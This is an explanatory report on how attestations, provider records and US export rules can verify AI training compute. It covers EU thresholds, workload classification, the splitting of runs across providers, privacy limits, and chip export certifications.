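# Voluntary attestations and audits of AI computing power: what they can prove and when they can be enforced

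## Who attests to what in the AI compute supply chain?

Companies train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips, wired together in data centres and running for weeks or months. A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Many researchers and some governments see computing power ("compute") as the part of AI development that outsiders can most easily follow, because large runs need so much hardware. Chips are also physical objects, so they are harder to copy than code or data, and very few firms can make the advanced ones.

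Officials seldom track the chips themselves. They rely on attestations, which are signed statements by a company about facts such as who uses its chips. European Union law requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), and the developer does the counting. Under a US export rule that took effect in November 2026, a chip supplier has to ask a foreign data centre who its customers are, as Jones Day explains in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a possible international system that would also begin with a notice from the developer. The company supplying the computing power would check the notice before granting access. Heim, Fist and colleagues warned in *Governing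 Through the Cloud* (2024) that self-reporting by AI companies may not always be reliable, because the incentives to obscure the results are growing.

A self-certification is an attestation that nobody outside the company has checked. A third-party audit is a check of the company's claims by someone outside it, whoever chooses and pays the auditor. Engineers also use "attestation" to mean hardware attestation, a message signed by a key inside a chip and reporting which software or settings the chip is running. The UN Scientific Advisory Board uses the verb both ways, for employees who "credibly attest" to their employer's claims and for devices that attest to their own measurements. A company's attestation can be false because a manager lied or was mistaken. Hardware attestation depends on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone who extracts the key can fake the message. *Mechanisms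 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes this point about chips that report their own location.

### From designer to developer

Many companies handle an AI chip before anyone trains a model on it. A designer such as Nvidia sends its circuit design to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one foundry, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. A packaging and test company then mounts the silicon in its housing and checks that it works.

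At the manufacturing stage, the statement that matters is about the chip's designer. Under the November 2026 rule, foundries and packaging companies need a US licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status, which depends partly on where it has its headquarters, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The manufacturer therefore has to know whose chip it is making, and it answers to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. Nobody can attest to anything about training at this stage, but manufacturers can give each chip a serial number, often burned into the chip itself, which an inspector could later match against a list.

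Server makers build the chips into computers and sell these directly or through resellers. Each seller knows its own buyer but may know little about the next one. Under the export rule, a company that exports or transfers the covered hardware without a licence must warn the recipient that a later switch to a restricted use needs BIS authorisation, and BIS expects the company to obtain and keep records of the data centre's own customer checks, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The data centre therefore attests to its supplier, which keeps the record. Heim and colleagues stress that keeping a record is a lighter duty than reporting it. In many cases they would have compute providers hold information until an authority demands it under an existing legal power, such as a warrant.

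The data centre supplies the building, power, cooling and network. A cloud provider rents out time on the chips, often in its own data centres. Both count as compute providers, companies that own or run AI chips and let others use them. A cloud provider's ordinary statements are the bills it sends to customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also directed US cloud companies to identify foreign customers who were training highly capable models and to report the training to the Secretary of Commerce. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

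The last party is the developer, which in the EU attests to the Commission. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) sets out the duties. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has met or will meet the 10²⁵ threshold, and include the information needed to demonstrate this. Developers of general-purpose models below the threshold must still record the computation used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, and give the relevant parts to the authorities on request.

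This chain has a large exception, because some developers are their own providers. Google and Meta run their own data centres, and other leading developers have close partnerships with the cloud companies that serve them. When a company with its own data centres attests as a provider to what it did as a developer, that is another self-certification, even if a different department signs it. Heim and colleagues argue that such a company should not escape oversight by calling its usage "internal". That is surely right, but it doesn't provide an independent party to confirm the company's statement.

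### Four kinds of claim

Statements made along the supply chain cover where the chips are, who uses them, how much computation a run took, and what the run did. People often confuse these four matters, but a true statement about one can leave the others unknown.

Location is the easiest to check by simple means. Inspectors can visit a site, count the chips and set up cameras to see that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin doing this at once if they had physical access. But accurate statements about a chip's location don't show who uses it. In the opening example of Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), an American chip sits lawfully in an overseas data centre and never moves, while a customer in a restricted country rents it remotely. Identifying the user means checking contracts and ownership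 to see who signed, who benefits and where the ultimate parent company is based. When a supplier does this, it is called a know-your-customer check.

Identifying a customer doesn't show how much computing it did in any one run; that requires records of chip time. Even a correct total reveals little about the content of the run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a "large leap" from finding a data centre to determining its use. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, explains that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in the code and data. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell large-scale training from other work, and measure its size, using information they mostly have already. They do not think a provider can currently confirm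 what kind of data went into a run, or whether the developer carried out a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

When a company offers an attestation, it helps to ask which of these matters it covers and whether the signer had a way to know the facts.

### How to count a training run

Regulators have settled on total computation as their measure of size, partly because it can be worked out from a few quantities. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission gives this formula for a run that uses the same chips throughout:

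*C* = *N* × *H* × *U* × *L*

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of chips, and *H* is the theoretical peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. *U* is the average fraction of that peak the chips achieve, which is below 1 because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. *L* is the length of the run in seconds. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

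One of the European Commission's examples is an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. At a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second per chip and 50% utilisation, the training used about 10²³ FLOP. At the same utilisation, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, would reach the legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over 23 days.

If the developer instead reports a utilisation of 20% for those same 23 days, the total falls to 4 × 10²⁴, well under the threshold. The cloud provider's bill would be the same, because the number of chips, their type and the length of the rental are unchanged. Utilisation is the hardest of the four inputs for an outsider to confirm.

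Honest reports can also be imprecise. The European Commission accepts any method that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, so a report of 9 × 10²⁴ is compatible with a true total of 1.17 × 10²⁵. Its guidelines also exclude some computation, including failed experiments whose results the developer discards, safety evaluations, and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. They do count the computation used to generate synthetic training data that the developer then discarded, unless the data are public. A provider's log of chip time and a developer's declared total will therefore disagree even when both parties report truthfully, so an auditor who treated every gap as a lie would accuse many honest people.

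For many large language models, training compute can also be estimated as roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Erben and colleagues would make developers report both estimates and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. They acknowledge that the two methods can differ by a factor of two without any dishonesty, and that comparing them would not expose fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs to both. The comparison should still catch careless errors.

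### Why "nothing else happened" is harder to support

A developer can show that a run took place by producing the model, the logs and the bill. Many rules need a stronger statement. If an agreement bans runs above some size, or requires developers to declare them all, compliance depends on whether there were any such runs that the developer didn't declare. A claim that nothing relevant happened beyond what was declared is called a completeness claim. Documents about the declared runs can't prove it, however many there are, because a single hidden run would make it false.

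Baker and colleagues divide the problem this way. One task is to check that declared uses of large-scale compute were what the company said they were. Another is to check that there were no undeclared uses, which requires accounting for the use of every known data centre and establishing that nobody has a hidden one or a large, scattered collection of chips. A cheat will target whichever check is weakest, so excellent records at known sites give little assurance if no one has looked for unknown sites.

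For the known sites, the usual proposal is compute accounting, which matches all the chip time a site could have supplied against the workloads it declares. If too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run, none took place at that site. A site with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days in a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP at half of peak speed takes about 234,000 of them, or roughly 0.6%, so an audit that accounted for 99% of the site's chip time would still leave room for such a run.

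In Shavit's scheme, chips keep occasional records of the models they are training, and a verifier (the party checking the prover's claim) inspects a random sample of the chips. To have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, the verifier would need to inspect about 771 of 100,000 chips each year. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the number rises to 24,300. Larger runs leave records on more chips, so a promise of "no run above this size" is much easier to support than a promise of no secret training at all.

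But the calculation depends on the 100,000 figure being correct. If the prover owns another 20,000 undeclared chips, the verifier's list is incomplete, and inspecting more chips from that list won't reveal the missing ones. This is why Shavit wants governments to track chips from the factory onwards. A developer can also rent from several providers, each of which could truthfully attest that it hosted no large run. Scher and Thiergart add that improvements in distributed training, where separate sites work on one model, may force inspectors to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. However, Erben and colleagues observe that relatively few actors currently have clusters large enough for runs above the EU threshold. While that remains true, a completeness claim about the biggest runs may be feasible.

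### What "enforceable" requires

An attestation is enforceable when someone has a duty to make it truthfully or to keep the promise in it, someone else can detect a breach, and an authority can impose a penalty for the breach. Existing arrangements tend to meet only some of these conditions.

The EU's obligations for developers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. From that date the law allows it to demand information, evaluate models, have a model recalled from the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

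In arms control, the body that detects violations is separate from those that punish them. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether states comply with nuclear agreements and refers apparent breaches to other states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Baker and colleagues apply this division to AI and address only detection, so an AI agreement would still need someone to refer breaches to.

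The EU now has more difficulty detecting false declarations than punishing them. A fine based on worldwide turnover can hurt a developer that sells in Europe, wherever it trained its model. But the evidence that its declared total was false may be held by a cloud company outside Europe, where about 75% of data centres are located. Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators any authority to obtain cloud providers' data. In the meantime, they suggest that developers ask their cloud providers for usage data as proof of compliance, though the providers would be free to refuse.

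## How much can a compute provider know about a training run?

A compute provider can learn a good deal about a customer's work without opening any files, because it must bill for the chips, keep the building cool and notice when a server fails. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of large and small firms to find out what providers record.

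The provider's most useful records are those it needs for billing, which show what type of chip the customer rented, how many, and for how many hours. A customer can fake much of its contact and payment information, but it would find these figures very hard or impossible to alter. Providers also monitor how much power a cluster (a group of linked servers) draws and how much data its servers exchange, mainly to keep the service running well. Some also log how busy each chip's processing cores and memory are. A customer can change these readings by rewriting its program, but this will probably make the program slower.

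But providers deliberately build their services so that they can't normally keep or inspect a run's code, training data or settings.

### Telling training from other work

The same chips can train a model one month and run inference the next, answering users' requests with the finished model. They can also simulate weather or render films. Workload classification means working out which of these a customer is doing.

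The simplest clue is the customer's order. A customer who asks for tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a very fast network is much more likely to be planning a large training run than one who rents a few machines at a time. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected such runs to have other recognisable features, with chips working at a fairly constant rate, servers exchanging data in regular patterns, and little traffic passing between the cluster and the internet.

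The regular patterns arise because, in a typical large run, groups of chips hold copies of the same model and work on different portions of the data. After each step, they must pool their corrections before any of them can begin the next. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports simple experiments that support the assumption that inference needs much less traffic between chips than training. The main threat to this assumption is better distributed training methods that need much less communication.

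Providers could check what a customer says about a job against the readings, which is easier than identifying an unknown job from scratch. In the procedure that Heim and colleagues sketch, a provider lists the few hardware set-ups it sells that could train a very large model. It runs known jobs on each of them and records the readings, then uses these to set simple limits or to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort new cases into categories. When a customer rents one of the set-ups, the provider asks what it is for and compares the answer with the readings. Staff follow up where the classifier is unsure.

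### How accurate is the classification?

When Heim and colleagues wrote, the best evidence came from a dataset of over 3,000 jobs at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology computing centre. Classifiers trained on it reached 95% accuracy in telling ten model designs apart. But researchers had produced most of the labelled jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware. Heim and colleagues also warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

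Later results are better. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine built-in measurements once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, across 1,404 runs of 162 different workloads. The runs covered nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop part to the B200 used in data centres. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, recognising 98.9% of the training and wrongly labelling 3.06% of the other work as training. On undisguised work, its accuracy was above 99% each time they tested it on a chip model left out of the data it learned from.

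They offer a physical explanation. To train on a piece of text, a chip must run the model forwards, as in inference, and then run a backward pass to calculate how to adjust each parameter. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, so training on a given amount of text should take roughly three times as much energy as reading it in inference. A developer can spread that energy use over a longer period but can't avoid it.

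Power draw alone reveals much about a workload. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) used an external probe to measure the current to a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. The 930 recordings lasted five seconds each and covered seventeen language models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on, and the step in which training updates a model's parameters was especially easy to recognise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies the same kind of measurement to work that an operator has declared.

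These experiments are very small compared with the runs regulators care about. Gargiulo measured one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used servers with at most eight. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a whole data centre, with one dominant job running over a background of smaller ones, but its power readings come from a mathematical model. Rahman and Tajdari found training on several chips easier to detect than training on one, because communication between the chips gives extra clues. It's plausible that this continues up to 20,000 chips, but they did not test it.

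False positives also matter more when training is rare. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier would flag all or nearly all of the 20, plus about 30 of the other 980, so most of the flags would be false. Their rates describe 30-second stretches of readings, and a provider could do better by combining many stretches from a job that lasts for weeks. But the errors are probably not independent, since a job that resembles training in one stretch is likely to resemble it in the next.

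Accuracy falls further when a customer deliberately disguises its work. Scher and Thiergart say many such methods look easy to fool, for example by training 20% more slowly so that the job resembles inference. A provider has good reason to question a customer whose readings don't match its declaration, but it would need more than a classifier's output to accuse that customer of breaking the law.

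### From chip-hours to a total

A provider can estimate the size of a run more easily than it can establish the run's type. Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate how much computation a customer used. The provider can apply the usual formula to billing figures, with an assumed average utilisation. Or it can use hardware measurements, such as counts of the instructions each chip executed or of the data moving in and out of its memory. Power readings also help, though a chip's power draw isn't proportional to the work it does.

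If the provider assumes 100% utilisation, the billing method gives an upper limit on the compute the customer could have used on those chips. Measurements make the estimate more accurate, but they still include everything the customer ran. A developer that rents a cluster for three months might use it for one large training run, or for a dozen small ones followed by a month of inference. To work out how much compute each workload used, the provider must rely on its classifier or on what the customer reports.

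Providers and regulators also need to agree on the chip's peak speed. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the European Commission's peak speed for the same chip, the formula gives about 38,000 chips.

### A run split over seven providers

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and achieves 40% of it. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

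20,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is six times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A single provider hosting the whole run could hardly miss it.

If the developer divides the work evenly among seven providers, each one supplies about 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and can truthfully attest that it hosted no run above the threshold. Seven is the smallest number that works, because with six providers each share would be just over 10²⁵. Researchers call this "structuring", after the practice of splitting a bank transfer so that no single payment is large enough for the bank to report.

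The developer could use the seven providers in two ways. It could use them one after another, renting all 20,000 chips from each for about 13 days and moving the partly trained model to the next. Or it could use all seven at once, with about 2,860 chips at each, and have the sites exchange updates over the internet. The first approach is technically easy because the training itself hardly changes. The second depends on the distributed training methods mentioned above. Seferis and Fist (2026) note in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that experiments with these methods had used only four sites of eight chips each, on models of up to about a billion parameters.

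A cautious provider might notice a possible reportable run on its own. If it works only from the bill and assumes full utilisation, its upper limit for the customer's compute is 2.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. It then can't rule out a reportable run and has a reason to ask questions. But if it accepts the customer's figure of 40% utilisation, its estimate is below the threshold and it has no reason to ask.

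Heim and colleagues were not very worried about structuring, in which a developer splits a run among providers to keep each share below the threshold. They reasoned that a developer that wants a model ten times the size of the threshold needs more than ten providers, and few providers could supply shares that large. Their argument holds when lawmakers set the threshold just above the largest existing models. If the threshold stays fixed while runs grow, splitting a large run becomes harder, but the threshold also covers many more ordinary developers, and those whose runs are only slightly above it need just two providers.

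### Which shared records would restore the total?

The seven shares can be added up only if the providers report jobs well below the legal threshold and use the same identifier for the same customer. Seferis and Fist build a detection scheme on these two requirements. Each provider checks each job against limits on total computation, rate of computation and the speed of the links between servers. It classifies a job as training if the job exceeds all three limits or the customer has declared it to be training, and as "potentially training" if the job exceeds only some of the limits.

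A central body (or the providers, by exchanging records) then gathers all such jobs belonging to one customer. It adds together jobs that run one after another, as well as simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If the combined total or rate of computation is too high, inspectors investigate. The shared record must therefore include the customer's identifier, the dates, the estimated computation and the amount of data sent to other sites.

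Seferis and Fist suggest that providers start recording jobs at 10²⁴ where the legal threshold is 10²⁶. With that floor, each of the seven providers in the example would report its 8.8 × 10²⁴, and the central body could add these up to the full 6.2 × 10²⁵. To keep every share below the floor, the developer would need to split the run into 62 equal shares. It could spread these over many accounts at a few providers, so the scheme depends on providers checking who really owns each account. Without that check, seven shell companies with different owners on paper would look like unrelated customers.

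The rate limit is meant to stop developers from evading the limit on total compute by training slowly. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a developer staying under it would need three to four years to train a frontier model, by which time others would have overtaken it. For a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and three years, the limit is about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which some 270 H100s can supply at 40% utilisation. Each of the seven providers would then flag its share of the example run on its own. But providers would also flag every other customer with 270 such chips, including those that run chatbots. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections to avoid missing a dangerous run, and they argue that few companies can afford to train at this scale. This assumes that few customers would be flagged, which may be true at 10²⁶ FLOP but is much harder to believe at 10²⁵.

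Seferis and Fist identify one technical way the scheme could fail. If separate groups of chips could train almost independently and combine their results only at the end, very little data would pass between sites and the central body would have no reason to add the jobs together. Researchers have trained parts of a model separately, but not at the frontier. The rest of the scheme is also untested on real records, and Seferis and Fist rely on assumptions about what providers can record. The largest assumption is political, because providers in the US, the EU and China would have to report to a common body or to each other. Heim and colleagues warn that exchanging customer records could raise competition-law problems even within one country.

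### What the records leave out

Even complete and honest records from every provider would leave out much that regulators want to know. President Biden's revoked executive order required developers to tell the US government whether they had used biological sequence data to train their largest models, how they had protected the finished models from theft, and how the models had performed in safety tests. Heim and colleagues point out that the order specified no way to verify these reports. Providers couldn't have verified them either, because a run on genetic sequences can take the same number of chip-hours as a run on novels, and a safety test is a small inference job among many others. The provider might see that a job ran, but not the questions put to the model or its answers.

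Providers also have trouble telling whether a run continues an earlier one. A customer that rents chips for a month may be starting a new model, or adding to one that it trained elsewhere or downloaded. The provider can measure how much data the customer uploads, but it can't tell from a file's size what is in it. An 800-gigabyte file could hold the 400 billion parameters of a half-trained model, at two bytes each, or just text. So the provider can attest to the computation it supplied, but not to the total that went into the model.

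Training and inference are harder to tell apart in reinforcement learning, because inference is part of the training. A model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and the developer may do it on different chips from those that adjust the parameters. A classifier monitoring the chips that produce the attempts could correctly classify their work as inference but fail to detect that it is part of a training run. Rahman and Tajdari don't list reinforcement learning among the types of training in their data, so their 98.2% figure is weak evidence about this case.

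The blurred line between training and inference affects how much computation counts toward a training run's total, as well as how the work is labelled. The EU's rules already count some computation that a provider would log as inference, such as generating synthetic training data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation, because developers can now improve a system's performance by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and because fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset) is becoming more powerful. If so, a provider should report total chip time as well as its best guess at what the chips were doing, since chip time will still be informative if the categories are no longer reliable.

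### When the provider is the developer

So far the provider has been independent of its customer and has kept its own records. It wants to keep the customer, but it has little to gain from a false statement and some reason to fear being caught in one. That independence is weaker when the provider and customer are close partners, and it disappears when they are the same company.

According to the OECD, cloud providers typically supply AI computing from massive data centres. Some of those providers also develop AI, and others have close ties to developers. In early 2024, OpenAI had a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic had ties to both Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues named such companies but did not estimate what share of frontier training capacity belonged to developers, and ownership may have shifted since. For any particular run, what matters is who controlled the chips and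 whether that company gains from the model.

In these cases Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both sides profit from fast progress. The technical evidence is also weaker, because a company that owns the machines controls the monitoring software as well as its own programs, while a customer who rents chips controls only the programs. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the readings are genuine, and an owner could feed the monitor invented readings or replay old ones from a harmless job. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that readings backed by the hardware would give more confidence that a report came from the chips in question, but anyone relying on the report would then have to trust the chip instead of the company.

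Heim and colleagues propose direct inspections, whistleblower protections, and rules that keep the computing business sufficiently independent of the AI business, perhaps as a condition of a licence to operate. They compare the problem to corporations running their own banks. Separating the two businesses should help against honest mistakes and may make lying more awkward because more people would have to take part, but it won't stop senior managers who control both businesses. Inspections and whistleblowers seem more promising because they don't depend on the company's willingness to report itself.

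Even then, the company that sold the chips would have a record of how many it delivered, and the electricity supplier would have meter readings. These records could show that a site was too small for the run in question, or that it was idle when its owner claimed to be using it. They can't show how a busy site's computation was divided among different models.

### The privacy objection

Customers may dislike this because they don't want a government to see their data or anyone to learn their trade secrets.

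Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, examines the first worry under US constitutional law. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys, so the provider can't read it. They also offer confidential computing, in which the chip shields data from the provider even while processing it. Lu argues that customers who take such steps have a reasonable expectation of privacy, and that forcing a provider to hand over their content may be an unconstitutional search. She thinks a law requiring providers to write decryption tools would probably also violate the First Amendment, because it would compel them to "speak" in code.

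Lu reaches a different conclusion about usage figures. She thinks a duty to report processing power or training time is probably lawful, because customers already give providers this information in the course of business, which weakens their claim to keep it private. Rules that require providers to make judgements are more problematic. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that providers report foreign customers' training runs if the model could help with malicious cyber activity, without explaining how a provider was to decide this. Providers could not have decided it from chip-hours, so they might have had to look at the model or its data. Lu is arguing for how courts should treat such rules, and a court could disagree. But her distinction is convenient, because the records she thinks governments may demand are also the ones providers are best able to vouch for.

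The other proposed answers mostly limit who sees the records. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Seferis and Fist would replace customers' names with identifiers in the shared records. Heim and colleagues also suggest that US providers could report on customers in allied countries to those countries' governments. This might avoid some of the legal disputes that have twice led Europe's top court to strike down data-sharing arrangements with the US.

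These answers work less well for trade secrets. A rival could learn a lot from the date and size of a training run, even with the name removed, because so few companies train at that scale. Detailed readings can reveal more. Rahman and Tajdari describe their own measurements as blind to content, but they also cite earlier work that recovered the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. A provider that stores one power reading a second reveals much less than one that stores ten million a second. Regulators therefore have good reason to collect coarse records routinely and ask for fine ones only when they have a specific suspicion.

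### Which claims can provider records support?

The ratings below assume an independent provider that keeps honest records and does not read its customer's data. If the developer owns the data centre, every statement in the table is a self-certification.

| Claim | Support from provider records | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The customer rented these chips for these hours | Strong | The provider needs the figures for billing, and the customer can hardly alter them |
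| The customer used no more than a given amount of computation here | Strong | Chips × peak speed × hours gives a ceiling |
| This company is the real user | Weak | Customers can fake account details; checks on ownership help |
| One particular run used a given amount of computation | Weak | The provider must know the utilisation and separate the run from other jobs |
| The work was training and not inference | Weak | Classifiers do well on up to eight chips, but large clusters and reinforcement learning remain open |
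| The customer's total across all providers stayed below a threshold | None from one provider; weak if providers pool records | Pooling fails if the customer hides behind several identities or uses a provider that doesn't report |
| The run did not continue an earlier one | None | The provider sees the size of an upload, not its contents |
| The developer used, or avoided, certain training data | None | Different data can take the same chip time |
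| The developer carried out a particular safety test | None | The provider can't see the questions or the answers |

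## What do export rules require chip makers and data centres to certify?

US export rules make companies sign statements about AI chips when a foundry ships a finished chip, when a seller sends chips to China, and when a foreign data centre rents out computing time. BIS, the agency that runs these controls, issued a rule on each between January 2025 and November 2026. All three are meant to keep computing power from companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide by the law firm Katten, calls these places the "Restricted Countries" and lists Macau and 24 others.

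### January 2025: the finished chip

Foundries used to rely heavily on their customers to tell them how powerful a chip would be. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security told them to treat the combination of more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (fast memory packaged with the processor) as a warning sign that a product probably needed a licence. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this didn't work well. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were fast enough to fall under the controls. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something faster. Foundries had trouble checking, because their contracts could forbid them to analyse the design file, and performance is hard to judge from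 one anyway.

BIS decided that a customer's attestation alone was "not sufficient". Under the 2025 rule it presumes that any logic chip made with a fairly modern process (16 nanometres or finer) is a controlled data-centre chip when a foundry or packaging company wants to ship it. The company then needs a licence for any destination in the world, unless it can overcome the presumption in one of these ways:

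- The chip's designer is "approved", meaning that US officials have vetted it, or "authorized", meaning that it has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, has no parent in a restricted country, and lets the foundry report on it to BIS.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the restricted countries, and attests to the number of transistors in the finished product.
- An approved packaging company does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

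The attested transistor count must be below 30 billion, or, for products without high-bandwidth memory, below 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. To estimate the count, the signer multiplies the area of each die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuit) by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up the dies in the package. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a package with one die of 250 square millimetres would pass with 25 billion transistors, but a second die of the same size would bring the total to 50 billion, which is over the limit.

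It is sensible to ask companies to sign this, because whoever packages a chip knows how many dies went into it, and the foundry knows which process it used. BIS keeps companies off its approved lists if they have never designed or packaged a chip and have no credible plan to, because they couldn't attest to the performance of chips they hadn't worked on.

The rules are less strict for approved designers. BIS lets them certify a chip's speed themselves, without requiring anyone to test it, because officials trust their compliance record, ownership and trading history. The original list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Alphabet.

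For authorized designers, the foundry must send BIS a quarterly report with the designer's name and address, the products and the quantities sold. The foundry also completes a know-your-customer form covering whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether it appears on a US screening list, and whether the deal has odd features, such as a freight company named as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be overpaying. An unresolved "yes" is a red flag, which the foundry must investigate before it ships.

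The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant authorized status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approval, and would have kept authorized status for only 180 days after applying. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (BIS, 2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026 to give designers more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications.

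### January 2026: chips for China

The next rule covers chips that BIS knows are powerful. BIS measures their speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

Before January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse a licence to send such chips to China. The new rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), allows case-by-case review for chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. To qualify, the applicant must certify a long list of facts, many of which it can learn only from the buyer.

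| What the applicant must certify or supply | Who holds the facts |
|---|---|
| The chip's speed, memory, connections and power use | The applicant; a laboratory tests most of these |
| Exports won't delay US orders or take foundry capacity from US users | The applicant |
| Exports of the chip to China and Macau, by total TPP, stay within 50% of US shipments | The applicant |
| No military, weapons or blacklisted user will get the chips, including remotely | The buyer and its customers |
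| The buyer's know-your-customer procedures and physical security | The buyer |
| A list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places | The buyer |
| Users of rented chips won't pass trained models to undisclosed users | The buyer and its customers |

If an exporter had shipped 400,000 H200s to US customers, for example, it could ask to send up to 200,000 to China. BIS can check these figures against sales records. The list of remote users is harder to rely on, because a Chinese cloud company has to include nearly every customer it intends to serve, and the list will go out of date as soon as the company signs up new ones.

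An independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States, though it may test a representative sample of the chips. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and do the testing there, so a chip made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States on its way to China. It must have no financial stake in any party to the deal and gain nothing from the export except its fee. It confirms that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, connection speed and packaged memory are no higher than the application stated. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use it then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

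This is a third-party audit, although the exporter picks and pays the laboratory. It covers the claims that least need auditing, since any competent laboratory can measure an H200's speed and BIS could do so itself. The rules don't require an independent check of the statements about who will use the chips in China. BIS does say it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

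In its paperwork estimate, the agency expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of work for applicants in total, or about 17 minutes per application. Seriously investigating a Chinese cloud provider's customers would take a company longer than that.

### November 2026: renting out the chips

Neither of those rules does much about a company that rents chips in a third country. BIS first dealt with foreign data centres by vetting them. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a status that let approved data centres receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) made this status part of a worldwide licensing system. Under the conditions BIS published, a data centre had to show that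 it met security standards for its buildings, networks and staff, or had a credible plan to meet them. It also had to be free of military and intelligence ties.

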